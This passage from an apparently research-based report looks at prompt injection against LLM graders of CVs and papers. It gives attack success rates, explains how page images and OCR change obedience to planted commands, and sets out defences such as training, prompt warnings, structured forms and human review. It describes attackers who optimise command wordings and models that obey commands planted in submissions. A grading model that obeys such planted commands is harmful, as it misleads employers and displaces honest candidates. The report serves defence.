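A canonicaliser has nothing to remove in these cases. Explaining one's work well is part of writing a good application, and no rule cleanly separates it from manipulation. An operator can still measure the problem before using a grader by rewriting a sample of submissions in several styles and counting how many decisions change. Macharla Vasu and colleagues recommend such tests, and the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 suggests that the results could affect which model an operator chooses.

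### Do page images weaken visible commands?

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues showed that models obey visible orders in page images less often than the same orders in text. Their simplest test used 21 pairs of harmless instructions that a model could not follow together, such as answering in French and answering in German. Models nearly always complied with a single instruction, whether it was text or an image. When they received one instruction as text and the other as an image, they followed the text more often, by ratios ranging from 2 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 to 1 for Kimi K2.6.

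One of their benchmarks, AgentDojo, tests an agent that carries out errands and encounters the inserted command in something it looks up, such as an email. The researchers started with seven fixed wordings. They then collected stronger attacks from a program that learned short suffixes by trial and error, an AI agent that rewrote whole messages, and 144 hours of work by human experts.

The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo cases in which at least one attack worked. The fixed wordings covered four kinds of task, while the collected attacks covered only banking.

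| Model | Fixed wordings, text | Collected attacks, text | Collected attacks, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 97.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2 | 83.3 | 31.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.8 | 77.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0 | 100.0 | 97.8 |

Page images helped Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini most. The two most resistant models improved by about 2 percentage points, which is a single case in a test of this size. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained almost nothing. Page images might therefore help an employer with a cheap model a great deal or hardly at all, and the employer would have to test that model to find out.

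The protection also depends on what the command asks for. In tests by Liu, Xu and colleagues, all six models followed commands to append a marker to the answer or put it in a special format less often when the commands were in images than when they were in text. GPT-5-nano appended the marker in 78 per cent of text trials and in none of the image trials. However, Qwen3-VL-8B still followed most image commands to replace its answer with a fixed phrase.

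These figures come from a small number of fixed wordings, and the protection weakened when an attacker could try several. The researchers wrote 16 versions of each command, ranked them on 30 documents, and tested the best ones on 60 others. With one version, Qwen appended the requested text 37 percentage points less often when reading images than when reading text. When the attacker could try eight versions, the difference was 3 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also lost most of its protection against appending and formatting commands, but kept it against replacement commands. GPT-5-nano kept a clear advantage for images throughout.

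A job applicant usually uploads one file and never sees the score, so eight attempts on the employer's own system are unrealistic. But an applicant who guesses which model the employer uses can test wordings on it privately, and a wording that works can spread through templates and videos, as hidden text already has.

The employer's prompt also affects whether the model obeys commands on the page. In another test, Liu, Xu and colleagues left the page unchanged and had the user either permit or forbid the operation it requested. When the user permitted the operation, Gemini obeyed every command, even those in images. When the user forbade it, Qwen still obeyed nearly all the appending and formatting commands in text but far fewer of those in images. A grading prompt should therefore forbid the model to act on requests in a submission, and this will probably work better if the submission is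 given as images.

Neither experiment asked a model for a grade, so the size of the benefit in grading remains uncertain. Both also used software that drew all the text in one plain style, whereas an applicant designs the page, and appearance can affect whether an attack succeeds. When Zhang, Baroian and colleagues put the same text inside a mock page of search results, attacks on three models succeeded 6 to 8 percentage points less often. A different design might make attacks succeed more often. The researchers say their method gives no protection when the untrusted material is already an image.

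Page images probably won't weaken the effect of praise or false claims either. The proposed explanation for the protection they offer is that models learn to treat pictures as content to read and describe. An applicant's boast about their experience works as content, so a model that reads it correctly takes in what the applicant wanted to convey.

### Why OCR can restore a command's force

Page transcription turns the page image back into text, so a visible command reaches the model in the form it is most likely to follow. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this with Qwen, using commands to append a marker or format the answer. On 89 documents, Qwen followed 71.0 per cent of the commands in the original text, 1.1 per cent in page images and 41.8 per cent in OCR transcripts of those images.

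OCR mistakes did little to protect Qwen, since a command with a misspelt word is still easy to understand. When the researchers corrected the mistakes within the command, Qwen produced an exact copy of the requested marker 14 percentage points more often, but it tried to carry out the command only about 3 points more often, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The cause seems to be instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to do what a user asks. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues compared models before and after this stage. For Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate of inserted commands rose from 2.4 to 69.0 per cent in text, but only from 0 to 4.8 per cent in images. A transcript therefore moves the applicant's words into the format in which the model has learned to follow commands most readily.

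Liu, Xu and colleagues also found that Qwen processes commands in text and images differently. When they blocked the rest of the model's input and output from drawing on the positions that held the command, successful appending fell from 91 per cent to zero for text, but only from 53 to 47 per cent for images. They had to block the whole page to bring the image rate to zero, apparently because the vision part of the model had spread the command across its representation of the page. A command in an image is therefore harder to remove inside the model, even though the model is less likely to follow it.

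A transcript lets a reviewer check what the grader read, while many models are less swayed by visible instructions when they read page images. To get both benefits, an operator can grade from images and produce a transcript for the reviewer, as long as it stays out of the grader's prompt. The reviewer would then be checking a separate reading of the page, which could differ from the grader's.

### False claims in plain sight

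Suppose an applicant plans to hide a list of skills in white text, then learns that the employer now grades page images. The simplest response is to type the same list in black. The grader then reads it as an ordinary part of the CV, and converting the document, by any method, does not reveal whether the list is true.

The change still has some value, because a recruiter can see the list and ask about it at interview, and an applicant who has made the claim openly will find it harder to blame on a template. But it only matters if somebody follows it up, and peer review of scientific papers suggests that reviewers often do not. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 contained fabricated citations, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The citations were visible, and a search would have exposed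 them.

LLM reviewers also struggle with invented evidence. In *BadScientist* (2025), an AI agent wrote fabricated papers for LLM reviewers to judge. The papers often won acceptance, sometimes from reviewers who had raised concerns about integrity. Models that tried to identify the fabrications did little better than chance. In one setup, OpenAI's o3 flagged 81.6 per cent of them but also wrongly flagged 44.9 per cent of the other papers. Newer models may notice more inconsistencies, but even a perfect reader couldn't detect a consistent lie about a previous job from the text alone.

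### Models trained to resist

Developers have made progress against crude orders, and Wanjura and colleagues found that frontier models mostly ignored simple demands for full marks. But results on AgentDojo show that resistance to simple attacks can be a misleading guide to resistance to stronger ones. In text, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the fixed wordings almost every time but fell to nearly all the collected attacks, while Claude Opus 4.7 held up much better. The collected attacks took expert effort and feedback that few applicants have, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to what we should expect in a hiring round.

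An employer with an open model can also train it to report inserted instructions instead of obeying them. Mu and colleagues did this using 10,000 ordinary examples of instructions and data, with an unrelated instruction inserted at a random point in the data. They compared this training with a line in the prompt that told the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat. Without either defence, the model rated 46.2 per cent of candidates whose CVs had not been manipulated as potential or strong matches.

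| Defence | Fall in attack success (percentage points) | Unmanipulated candidates accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt warning | 10.1 | 33.7 |
| Training | 15.4 | 35.9 |
| Both | 26.3 | 26.8 |

The combined defence rejected more than two in five of the honest candidates whom the undefended model would have accepted. The original decisions were not necessarily right, but a defence against cheating should not change decisions about people who did not cheat. Both measures seem to have made the model more likely to reject candidates whether or not they cheated. This effect may be specific to Mu and colleagues' prompt and training data. An operator can check for it by grading a set of honest submissions with and without the defence.

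In the same experiment, such training reduced the success rate of keyword lists by only 4 percentage points, from 16.3 to 12.3 per cent, because a list of keywords contains no instruction. False job requirements succeeded about 81 per cent of the time with or without the prompt warning, and training reduced that to 55 per cent.

Putting delimiters around the submission takes less work, but real models sometimes still follow instructions inside them. Delimiters stopped every attack in Barach's test because the simulated grader never followed instructions inside them.

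### Fixed fields and checked claims

Baxi and colleagues recommend that employers rely less on free-form self-description and more on structured facts. Many screening systems already turn a CV into a form with fields for job titles, dates and degrees. If the grader sees only the form, there is no field for praise or instructions to the grader, and a confident tone loses most of its effect.

The software that fills in the form is often a language model too, so a visible command could still influence it. The form limits the damage because a date field can accept only a date, and ordinary code can calculate the years of experience from the dates instead of trusting a total. If the software also has to record where on the page it found each entry, a person can check a suspicious one in seconds. Baxi and colleagues did not test this design, and its benefit will depend on how strictly the form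 constrains the answers.

Fixed fields don't prevent lies and may make them more effective, because an invented qualification fits the form as well as a real one. Removing the prose also removes details that might have made an experienced reader doubtful, such as a vague account of a supposedly senior job. Forms are unsuitable for essays and research papers, because the grader is meant to assess the writing and the argument.

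The main advantage of a form is that it produces claims someone can check against other sources. A university can confirm a degree, and an issuing body can confirm a certificate. Conference software can look up every reference in a paper, which might have exposed the invented ones at NeurIPS. A reference that can't be found does not prove dishonesty, since the author may have mistyped a title or trusted a chatbot, but the reviewer then knows where to look. Work experience is harder to confirm, and checking laboratory results may require the original data. *BadScientist* calls for such checks on where evidence comes from, along with mandatory human oversight.

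Checking every claim in every application would cost most employers too much. They can reasonably wait to check until they have a shortlist, as many already do with references. But by then a false claim may have pushed an honest candidate off the list, so when an employer removes someone after a failed check, the next candidate in the ranking should get the place.

### Human review near the cut-off

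Baxi and colleagues also suggest closer scrutiny near decision thresholds, where a small influence on the grader can change the result. Human reviewers can then focus their limited time on cases where the model's bias towards confident wording may have decided the outcome. They can compare the evidence in two applications and ignore how confidently each is worded.

Human reviewers often disagree on this task, however. Mu and colleagues' three raters judged 61 pairs of candidates and jobs, and all three agreed on whether the candidate was a match in only 41 per cent of cases. This implies that two raters agreed about 61 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 53 per cent expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.167. Having a single reviewer decide cases near the cut-off may therefore replace the model's bias with the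 reviewer's own. Several reviewers with an agreed marking guide would probably do better.

Reviewers should find it much easier to spot a visible instruction to the grader than to judge who deserves the job, but they have to read the submission that contains it. In Baxi and colleagues' mixed pool, an instruction moved a weaker candidate almost to the top with DeepSeek-V3.2, far above any cut-off where a recruiter would look closely. Someone therefore has to check every shortlisted submission for instructions to the grader, including those with the highest scores.

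Candidates just below the shortlist cut-off also need attention, because a manipulated CV that rises to the top pushes the last person off the shortlist. A reviewer who reads a few applications below the cut-off can find that person even if nobody has identified the manipulated CV.
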